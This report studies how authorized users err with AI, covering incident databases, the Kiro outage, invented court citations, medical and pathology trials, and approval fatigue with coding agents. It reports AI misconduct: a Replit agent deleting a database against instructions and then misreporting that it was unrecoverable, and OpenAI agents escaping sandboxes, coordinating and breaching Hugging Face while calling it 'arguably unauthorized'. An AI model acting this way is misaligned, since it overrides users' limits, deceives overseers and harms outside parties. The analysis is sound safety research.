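| Other intent | 12 | 1% |

An authorized user's error would be coded as both human and unintentional. The database's summary counts the two separately, so anywhere from 0 to 281 incidents could be both. Much of the 281 is probably fraud, since the largest risk category, malicious actors and misuse, has 283 incidents.

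MIT's scheme also has a category for overreliance and unsafe use, which comes closer to what authorized users do wrong. It belongs to the human-computer interaction domain, which has at most 40 of the 988 incidents, or 4 percent, because the five largest domains hold 948 and it is not among them.

User errors could also be among the 699 incidents coded as AI. The classifier assigns each incident one main cause, and it seems to assign AI readily. At least 127 incidents are coded both "AI" and "intentional", because 416 are coded intentional and only 289 have a human or other cause. A scam that uses a cloned voice could be coded this way even though a person planned it.

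The OECD's entries record the industry, the type of harm, the people affected and the system's degree of autonomy. They have no field for whether a person made an error.

As in aviation, the share of AI incidents attributed to humans has risen, but at least partly because of attackers rather than authorized users. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that this share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to AI's lack of capability or robustness fell. The share involving fraud and scams also rose every year, and systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents.

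The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of MIT's classifier on 10 incidents. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research coded the incident reports separately, then settled their differences. On cause, intent and timing, all eight language models tested matched the reviewers' final codes more often than the reviewers had initially matched each other. But the reviewers had only the reports to work from, so this test, like the agreement checks in the FAA studies, does not show whether the causes given in the reports were correct.

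Nobody can calculate an incident rate from these collections, because nobody knows how many times people used AI without incident. The counts are also incomplete. Journalists cover only some incidents, and people submit only some of those to the AI Incident Database, its editor Daniel Atherton told TIME. Coverage also depends on where the editors look. The AI Incident Database (2026) reported that Atherton had been searching Balkan news sources for incidents missed earlier.

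When an incident has the same causes, harms and AI system as a known one, the database also groups it under the first report as a "variant". If a thousand people made the same mistake with the same chatbot, their mistakes could appear as one incident.

### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking spending on Amazon Web Services (AWS), stopped working for about 13 hours in one of the cloud service's two regions in mainland China. An engineer had been working with Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, which can make changes itself as well as suggest them. Docker, which sells tools for isolating software, writes that the engineer had asked for help with a small bug.

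The Financial Times reported the outage in February 2026. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarizes its account, from four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, an AI agent, make changes, and it determined that it should "delete and recreate the environment", the setup in which the service ran. According to The Stack, a senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening, and that such outages were "small but entirely foreseeable".

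Kiro normally needs two people's approval to push changes, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*. But it had the permissions of the engineer running it, which were broader than expected.

Amazon replied publicly that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions an employee works under), and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. It said that only one service in one of its 39 regions had gone down, that no customer had inquired about it, and that the newspaper's claim of a second outage was false. Amazon told CRN that Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action unless the user configures it otherwise (*AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*). TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* pointed out that Amazon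 did not confirm or deny that the agent had deleted anything.

Both accounts of the December outage can be true. They give different answers to a coder who has to choose one cause:

| | Amazon's account | The Financial Times' account |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | A role had broader permissions than expected | The agent chose to delete and recreate the environment |
| Main cause in MIT's scheme | Human | AI |
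| Latent error | The misconfigured role | Permissions that let the agent act alone |
| Active error | None described | Engineers let the agent work without intervening |

The user error Amazon describes is a latent error, and the engineer using Kiro may not have made it. Amazon has not said who set up the role. It argues that any tool could have caused the outage, which explains why the deletion was possible but not why it happened. An engineer with the same permissions might have fixed the bug with a smaller change. Outsiders cannot judge how likely that was, because Amazon has not published a record of the agent's instructions and actions.

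The outage also had organizational factors under either account. Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems only after the outage, so the earlier rules had let one person's excessive permissions go unchecked. Engadget reports that managers had set a goal of 80 percent weekly use of Kiro and were tracking adoption closely. An analyst using HFACS, the aviation scheme, could record both as organizational influences.

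Amazon sells Kiro subscriptions, so it has a reason to blame the permissions rather than Kiro. But it attributed a much larger outage in October 2025 to a bug in its automation software, not to its staff. The newspaper's anonymous sources may also have had grievances.

The same argument came up in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon said only one of those incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let a team's user error spread further than it should have.

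Both public collections follow the newspaper's account. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), the classifier coded the main cause as AI, the intent as unintentional and the risk as lack of capability or robustness. The entry also lists Cost Explorer, the spending dashboard that failed, among the AI systems involved. Of its five reports, one is Amazon's reply and the others mainly retell the newspaper's story. One retelling, the blog post *How an AI Bot Named Kiro Took Down AWS Cost Explorer* (2026), presents the anonymous claims as fact, though it also gives the inherited permissions as the root cause.

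The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), which a language model wrote, attributes the outage to a malfunction and calls Kiro's changes "unauthorized". If Amazon is right, the problem was that the role's permissions did authorize those changes.

### Invented citations in court

Court filings give a clearer record of authorized users' errors, because opposing lawyers and judges look up the cases a filing cites. Language models sometimes invent cases or quotations from real ones. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, lists decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented content. He also includes some in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

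On October 10, 2026, the list had 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 so far in 2026.

More recent data suggest that the growth has stopped, at least for now. *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Even so, the United States had more cases in the first half of 2026 (574) than in all of 2025 (526), according to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings*.

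Users may have started checking citations, or the tools may have improved. Judges may also have stopped remarking on a familiar problem, and researchers may not yet have found the latest decisions.

Canada's yearly totals show no such decline. *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (Droit-inc, 2026), which draws on a separate database, reports 104 decisions in 2025 and 146 in the first nine months of 2026. People representing themselves were involved in 83 percent of the Canadian decisions examined. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) counts 100 confirmed and suspected cases.

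These figures cannot show the overall error rate, or whether people without lawyers make this error more often than lawyers do, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI. The 1,492 decisions would represent about 1 filing in 67 if Americans had made 100,000 filings with AI's help, and about 1 in 6,700 if they had made 10 million.

In nearly every case, the model invents something and the person does not check it. Courts record the person's failure, since lawyers are responsible for what they sign. Someone using MIT's scheme could reasonably classify the same event as false or misleading information, with AI as the main cause. Courts often do not learn which tool was involved. For about four in five of the American lawyers' entries, the database lists the tool only as "implied" or "unidentified".

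Of the entries where the tool is known, roughly 30 to 40 involve a product sold to lawyers, such as Westlaw's CoCounsel. A federal appeals court warned in April 2026 that the risk of errors remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers. A lawyer has more reason to trust such a product than a general chatbot, and may check its output less.

Pfefferkorn observed in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persisted despite court orders and ethics courses on the use of AI.

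Most of these people seem to have meant no harm, but some entries involve more than error. In the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, the judge found that two lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly because they had made misleading statements to the court. The harm is usually modest. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a New York judge as saying that such filings waste the court's and the other side's time and money, and Charlotin told AFP that lawyers who file them sometimes still win.

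### Deleted files and databases

Docker describes an AI agent that wiped a developer's entire Mac by running `rm -rf ~/`, which deletes the user's home folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Like any program, an agent normally has all the permissions of the person who starts it unless someone restricts it.

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out. He had told it repeatedly not to change anything without his approval. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it. Replit's chief executive apologized, and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically.

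Lemkin had given the agent an instruction, but the software did not enforce it. If the agent had lacked permission to delete the live database, it could not have done so, however it interpreted his instructions. Lemkin was an authorized user, but the most important human error was arguably Replit's, because it let the agent access the live database. When people run agents on their own computers, there may be no such company to blame, because the same person often chooses the permissions and starts the agent.

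According to TechTarget, the software company SonarSource surveyed 1,100 developers about code written with AI. Ninety-six percent said they did not fully trust it to work correctly, but only 48 percent said they always checked it before adding it to a project. SonarSource sells tools for checking code, so it benefits from such findings.

Automation bias does not explain these answers well, since the developers did not trust the tool. An analyst quoted by TechTarget blamed pressure to deliver faster, which is an organizational factor.

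### Misconfigured evaluations at Anthropic

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations. The incidents went back to April. The staff who set up the evaluations were authorized users as well as developers.

Their misconfiguration was a latent error, and the models then carried out the intrusions. A model in a hacking evaluation is told to break into something, so a model connected to a real system by mistake may only be following its instructions. The model's conduct matters more if it had signs that the target was real and continued anyway.

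Either a correct setup or a more cautious model might have prevented the breaches. In the breach of Hugging Face that same month, by contrast, models escaped from an isolated test environment, according to the OECD's summary.

Anthropic's disclosure also shows how much the record depends on what companies report. An outside organization may know that someone broke into its system without knowing that the intruder was an AI model or why it was there.

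### What goes unreported

An AI user's error usually enters one of these collections only if someone notices it, connects it with AI and makes it public, and a journalist finds it worth reporting. A deleted database or an outage at Amazon can meet all these conditions. A clerk who accepts a wrong summary of a contract may never learn it was wrong, and a colleague who catches the mistake will probably correct it without telling anyone.

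If user errors and AI faults become public at different rates, the record can greatly distort the share of harms that users cause. As an invented example, suppose that in one year users' errors cause 1,000 harms and AI systems' own faults cause 100, and that 1 percent of the first group and 50 percent of the second become public. The record would then contain 10 user errors and 50 AI faults, so users would account for 17 percent of recorded harms, though they caused 91 percent of all harms.

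Bias can also exaggerate users' share of the incidents. Companies have a commercial reason to blame a failure on user error, and court records more reliably identify the person who filed an invented citation than the tool that produced it.

Mandatory reporting will fill only part of the gap. The EU's AI Act and a California law require developers to report certain incidents to authorities, but TIME notes that only the most serious meet the threshold. Errors by ordinary users would seldom qualify.

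Reporting systems in aviation, health care and industry collect near misses as well as accidents. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) compares these with incidents involving AI agents, and cites HFACS as an example of how to classify causes. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), one scheme that researchers have applied to that database relates a system's goals and methods to the technical causes of its failure. This helps engineers, but the scheme has no obvious category for causes such as an employee's fatigue or a badly chosen permission.

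The records show that authorized users of AI cause harm without intending to, and that the same few errors recur, such as accepting output without checking it and giving an agent more access than it needs. In most of the cases described here, the AI system also did something wrong, so more reliable systems would prevent many of these incidents even if users kept making the same errors. But the records cannot show how many incidents would remain, or how often people already make errors with systems that work as intended.

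## What happens in experiments when people use AI that performs well alone?

In an experiment, unlike in the incident records, researchers know the right answer and how many people attempted the task. They can therefore calculate how often people make mistakes when using a system that could have given them the right answer.

### Members of the public and medical advice

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 adults in Britain to imagine having the symptoms described in a short written story. Three doctors had revised the ten stories until they agreed on the best response to each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms in each story.

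The researchers assigned people at random to four groups. Three groups had to consult a language model (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website. Each person handled up to two stories, which gave 600 answers per group. People chose a response and named the conditions behind it. The researchers counted the named conditions as right if at least one was on the doctors' list.

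They also gave the full stories and the same questions directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer included one | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the best response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
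| User chose the best response | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% | at most 44.2% |

The control group chose the best response about as often as the people who used a language model. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs, though it still named one less than half the time.

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases. They named one in about 69 percent of their conversations with users, and the users named one in no more than 35 percent of their answers. The models did worse in conversation partly because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made errors. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain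 in very similar words, and one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss, of at least 34 points, happened between the conversation and the user's answer. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34 percent of them were right. Users listed 1.33 conditions, and 38.7 percent of those were right, only slightly better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

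A coder could classify the missing symptoms as a user error or, equally, as a design flaw in a model that failed to ask about them. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and Bean and colleagues point out that doctors interview patients for that reason.

The comparison with the models alone exaggerates the gap somewhat. The models read a text in which doctors had included all the important symptoms, and nobody who falls ill at home has such a text. The users' lists of conditions were also short, and a longer list has more chances to match the doctors' list. Even alone, the models averaged only 56 percent at choosing the response. The comparison with the control group avoids these problems, and it showed no benefit from using the models.

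The usual tests would not have predicted this. Bean and colleagues matched their stories with 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions matched to a story while its users scored below 20 percent on the story itself. The researchers also replaced the human participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61 percent of the time, and they did poorly on different stories than people did.

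The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. More medical knowledge alone would probably not help much with naming conditions, since the models already did that about 95 percent of the time. A model that asked for missing symptoms, or made clear which condition was most likely, might reduce both losses.

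### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested how well doctors with 20 hours of AI training judged a model's suggestions. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 doctors worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted serious errors. About 70 percent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT.

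Doctors offered error-free ChatGPT advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, according to the health newsletter AI-Rx. Those offered advice with errors scored 14 points lower, and their accuracy in naming the most likely diagnosis was 18.3 points lower. The newsletter attributes the 14-point gap to "AI exposure", but both groups could use ChatGPT, so the gap measures the effect of errors in the advice.

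Without a group that had no AI, the trial cannot show whether doctors would be better off avoiding it. Suppose that right advice adds 4 points to a doctor's score and wrong advice takes away 10. Doctors who always got right advice would then score 14 points more than doctors who always got wrong advice. The AI would still help on average if it was wrong in fewer than

4 / (4 + 10) = 29 percent

of cases. If right advice added only 1 point and wrong advice took away 13, the limit would be 7 percent.

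GPT-4o has been superseded, but that matters less here than in the Oxford experiment, because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A newer model gives wrong advice less often, but doctors may still miss it when it does. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, have since randomized 72 AI-trained doctors in a trial of prompts meant to make them match their scrutiny to the model's accuracy. The trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences mentions ChatGPT-5.1, but the trial wasn't designed to compare generations of models.

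Two experiments with pathologists, who examine tissue samples, used the errors that image-analysis software made by itself. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumor cells in a sample, first alone and then with AI advice, and the researchers checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of a 25 percent threshold. In 560 assessments with AI, the pathologists switched sides to agree with the software 67 times. They corrected an error of their own in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38, or 7 percent of all assessments. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct judgments more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

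*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more favorable result from a randomized trial in which pathologists worked both with and without AI. The software's answer was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3 percent). Accuracy fell with AI in 32 readings (0.6 percent), fewer than the number in which it improved. In 12 of those 32, the pathologist had adopted a wrong answer from the software. The paper introduces the software it tests, so its writers had an interest in a good result.

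In the lung trial, pathologists rarely adopted a wrong answer, largely because the software rarely gave one. In about 1 in 10 of the cases where the software was wrong (12 of 120), they adopted its answer and made an error they would otherwise have avoided. If the software had been wrong ten times as often and the pathologists had behaved the same way, they would have made about 120 such errors.

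Explaining the AI's advice does not reliably solve the problem. *AI Consilium*, a 2026 paper on medical second opinions, describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which deliberately biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Pictures showing what the AI had based its answer on did not eliminate the effect.

### When people do better with AI

The same paper summarizes several trials in which doctors could use language models. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a second trial by the same group, GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about patient care but made them slower. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but *AI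 Consilium* notes that neither way of working was clearly better than the AI alone.

A review by Wang and colleagues found that, on average, clinicians with language models outperformed clinicians without them on several kinds of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied widely, and journals may have been more likely to publish successful trials than failed ones. A 2026 dermatology study is titled *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*.

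Whether AI improves doctors' work is a separate question from whether doctors improve the AI's work. A hospital that already employs doctors can gain from AI even if the AI alone would score higher. But if the AI alone scores higher, some of the remaining errors come from doctors who rejected or misunderstood good advice. These trials mostly used written cases, so the AI did not have to examine a patient or decide what to ask.

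Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues at MIT pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, and it did better at creating content than at making decisions. As AI systems improve, people will less often be more accurate than the AI.

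### Detection without AI after doctors get used to it

Bainbridge warned that operators lose skills they no longer practice. During a colonoscopy, software can mark possible polyps on the doctor's screen, and a doctor who relies on it may search less carefully when it is off. In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues tested this at four centers in Poland. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

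*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives their figures, which cover only procedures done without AI in the three months before the centers introduced the software and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found an adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent). The 95 percent confidence interval for the 6-point drop is 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

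The study cannot show that the software caused the drop, because it had no comparison group of doctors assigned to work without AI. Patients in the later months may have had fewer adenomas, or the season or some other change at the centers may have affected detection. The researchers adjusted for some differences and still found lower odds of detection (odds ratio 0.69), but they could adjust only for what they had measured. Even if AI was the cause, six months of data cannot show whether doctors lost a skill or temporarily stopped looking as hard.

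Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, and then without it again. These are the shares of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters:

| | Before | With AI | After removal |
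|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount with AI. This is also a simple case of a person and an AI doing better together than either could alone, because the software cannot steer the instrument.

Neither group got significantly worse after the software was removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI in their other procedures, and that the effect may fade once AI is removed. The results may also conflict less than they seem to, because a moderate decline would be consistent with both. For the experienced doctors in Norway, the odds ratio was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12, while the Polish interval runs from 0.53 to 0.89.

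The Norwegian study was not randomized either. The less experienced doctors were still learning during its many months, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. It used only the second version of one commercial product and did not test later software.

### Approving an agent's actions

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its requests for permission to act, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) quotes an earlier figure of 93 percent for the same product. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because if 1 request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9 percent of requests.

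Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier requests. This resembles the supervisor who stops checking a technician's work, except that here the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

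The company sells an automated check as part of the product and used these results to argue that it should replace manual approval, so it had a reason to want human reviewers to do badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file were deleted. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The choice of model hardly matters, because the researchers supplied the dangerous command.

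Users can also stop reviewing altogether. Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. But when Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39 percent of the time, perhaps because plans are easier to judge than commands and come up less often.

People who review finished code behave differently from people who approve commands, but they also seem to scrutinize less as they gain experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents, in public projects during the first seven months of 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second half. Between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience, it rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, while the average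 number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 percent. Over the same months, approval of code written by people fell in the same projects.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because reviewers with good reason to trust the agents more would still have inspected the code as thoroughly. That argument is weak, since better code also gives a reviewer less to comment on. The agents received updates during those months, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the agents' code improved. They acknowledge that the rise in approvals could be rational if it did.

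Developers still often approve the actions of newer agents without looking closely. For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. The developers had used coding agents for a median of a year, and 64 percent often approved at least one of seven types of action without looking closely. They most commonly did this for access to the internet or outside tools (36 percent) and least commonly for reading passwords and other sensitive files (21 percent). The overall rate was 61 percent among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67 percent among the others, which was not a significant difference.

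Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents did not report being more careful either. Of these developers, 70 percent said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of the rest. Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, because heavy users may hear about more problems and approve more requests, and the difference remained. Developers on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action. These are self-reports from volunteers who do not represent all developers.

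Experienced users may also supervise differently. An earlier Anthropic study, summarized in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, found that experienced users of Claude Code approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted the agent more often. Watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong may catch more errors than clicking through every request. This can stop a bad plan that unfolds over several minutes, but not a command that deletes a folder at once. Only 20 percent of the developers in the 2026 survey kept or checked a log of what their agents had done, so many of the others would have trouble discovering an error they had not seen happen.

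## How do AI users differ from pilots and plant operators?

Pilots and reactor operators have to qualify before they start work and pass regular tests to keep the job, but no law required the people in these experiments to qualify before using an AI system. This and other differences could make the older accident records a poor guide to AI. Some of the differences suggest that AI users will err more often than operators did, and others suggest that their errors will matter less.

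### Licenses and training

An American airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flying to earn the required certificate, and a further qualification for each type of large jet. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactor operators individually, and their plants must test them every year. Both groups follow written procedures for most of what they do, including many emergencies. A new chatbot user usually needs only an email address, and often has no procedure for deciding which answers to check.

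The contrast is weaker for chemical plants. American rules require companies to train the operators of hazardous processes, with a refresher at least every three years, but the federal government does not license those operators. Some AI users do hold a professional license, but lawyers have still filed citations invented by AI. Wrong AI advice also misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial despite their training in AI, though untrained doctors might have done worse.

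Licensing also gives regulators a way to fix a problem once they find it. After Air France 447, American regulators could require airlines to train their pilots to handle stalls. No authority can require every chatbot user to take a course, but an AI developer can change the product for all its users overnight, much faster than a profession can be retrained.

### Bounded and open-ended tasks

An airline crew has the defined job of flying people or cargo from one airport to another. Human reliability analysis depends on tasks being defined this way, because an analyst has to list the steps of a task before estimating the chance of an error at each. The same AI model may summarize a contract for one person and explain a rash to another, and nobody could list the steps in everything its users do.

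This is also a problem for safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates their formal introduction in Britain's nuclear industry to 1965 and quotes a definition that limits them to "a given application in a given operating environment". *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) makes its main claim only for a system "operating within its defined scope". A developer could satisfy that claim by defining the scope narrowly, but a user who went outside it would lose the assurance, perhaps without knowing.

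*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a safety case need not be restricted to one use, and that the relevant context will often be many users working with the system in open-ended ways. The developer would then need evidence about how ordinary people behave, much as the safety case for a medical pump needs evidence about how nurses behave.

Anthropic's test with planted commands is evidence of this kind. Suppose that the safety case for a coding agent counted the user's approval as a layer of protection, with the tenfold credit that chemical companies give an operator's response to an alarm. Users would have to stop 9 dangerous commands in 10. Anthropic's testers let 86.4 percent through, so their approval reduced the risk by a factor of only

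1 / 0.864 = 1.16

People working on their own projects might do better, but the developer would have to show it.

AI can also do bounded work, such as marking possible polyps or issuing refunds below a fixed limit, and a safety case for such work could look much like the pump's. Pilots' work is less bounded than their manuals suggest, since they often meet hazards the designers did not fully cover.

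### Reporting and denominators

American airlines must notify the NTSB of an accident immediately, and nuclear plants must report the most urgent events to their regulator within an hour. The public depends much more on AI companies to disclose their incidents. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its agents' breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators about more than 80. No court has tested this claim, and most of the incidents may have done little harm.

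The NTSB also decides for itself how far back to trace an accident. By contrast, Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyze the breach but limited them to events from July 7 to July 13. That period excluded warnings OpenAI had missed in May and June. METR estimated that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It cautioned that the logs were huge and incomplete and that it had used AI agents to help read them, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026).

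IATA can divide the number of accidents by the number of flights. AI developers log how people use their systems, so they could publish a denominator too, but they have no unit as obvious as a flight. A "use" of AI can be a single question or an agent's whole week of work. If users' errors cause one harm per 10,000 sessions and the average session has 50 actions, the rate is also one per 500,000 actions. Anyone comparing two years would have to use the same unit for both and allow for sessions getting longer. Counting the harms is even harder, because the damage from a wrong summary happens where the developer cannot see it.

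### Faults that every copy shares

Two pilots at different airlines rarely make the same error on the same day, but copies of an AI model tend to have the same faults because they run on identical parameters, the numbers set during training.

Suppose a million people ask a model for advice every day, and the chance of a harmful answer is 1 in 1,000. If the harmful answers are independent, about 1,000 people get one each day, and the number almost always falls between 900 and 1,100. If all the copies fail together, nobody gets a harmful answer on 999 days out of 1,000, and all million people get one on the remaining day. Both cases average 1,000 harmful answers a day, so the rate does not distinguish between them. In the second case, the chance of a whole year without a harmful answer is 69 percent, so a clean record would be weak evidence of safety.

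Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. In the British medical experiment, nearly identical descriptions of a brain bleed got opposite advice. But at least eight states have sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot harmed children and gave adults dangerous medical advice, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the states are right, one product's behavior harmed people in many places.

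Shared faults also make one copy of a model a weaker check on another, because the second copy would tend to miss the same errors, as dependent checkers do in human reliability analysis.

Older industries have shared faults too. The same software contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in less than five months. But one repair can also fix a fault that every copy shares. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks from AI, tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the separate biological filters switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model rarely refused a set of risky requests about evading screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused all of them.

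### Systems that can refuse a request

Flight-envelope protection blocks some of a pilot's commands, but it only compares the aircraft's state with fixed limits. A language model can also take account of what the user seems to want. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes training the company's model to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and to respect safety restrictions.

Refusals like these mainly stop deliberate misuse. An authorized user's error usually looks like an ordinary request. Deleting a folder, for example, is harmful only if it is the wrong folder. A model with information about the user's project might detect that the folder held the only copy of something and request confirmation before deleting it. A valve or an autopilot could hardly do that, so in principle AI could catch mistakes in the user's plan that earlier machines would have carried out. To do so, it would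 have to request confirmation at the right moments, which OpenAI's recent models have had trouble doing.

### Has AI become reliable enough for the comparison?

In the worked calculation about proofs, users accounted for nearly all of the remaining risk only once the component almost never failed. AI systems in 2026 still cause serious harm when no user makes an error.

The Hugging Face breach is the clearest case. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must find and exploit flaws in software. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access, but they could install software through an internal service called Artifactory. They found flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had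 meant them to work separately. Some then looked for answers to the tasks on other companies' systems. On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face passwords that users had accidentally exposed, and the next day agents began running their own code on Hugging Face's servers.

Much of the trouble came from tasks that may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board during the breach. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but still served the goal. Other agents read the board and declined to take part, so copies with the same training did not all behave alike.

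The breach is weaker evidence about the AI that customers use. OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible and had given it fewer safeguards than its products have. In OpenAI's own later tests, running the model with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software made attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

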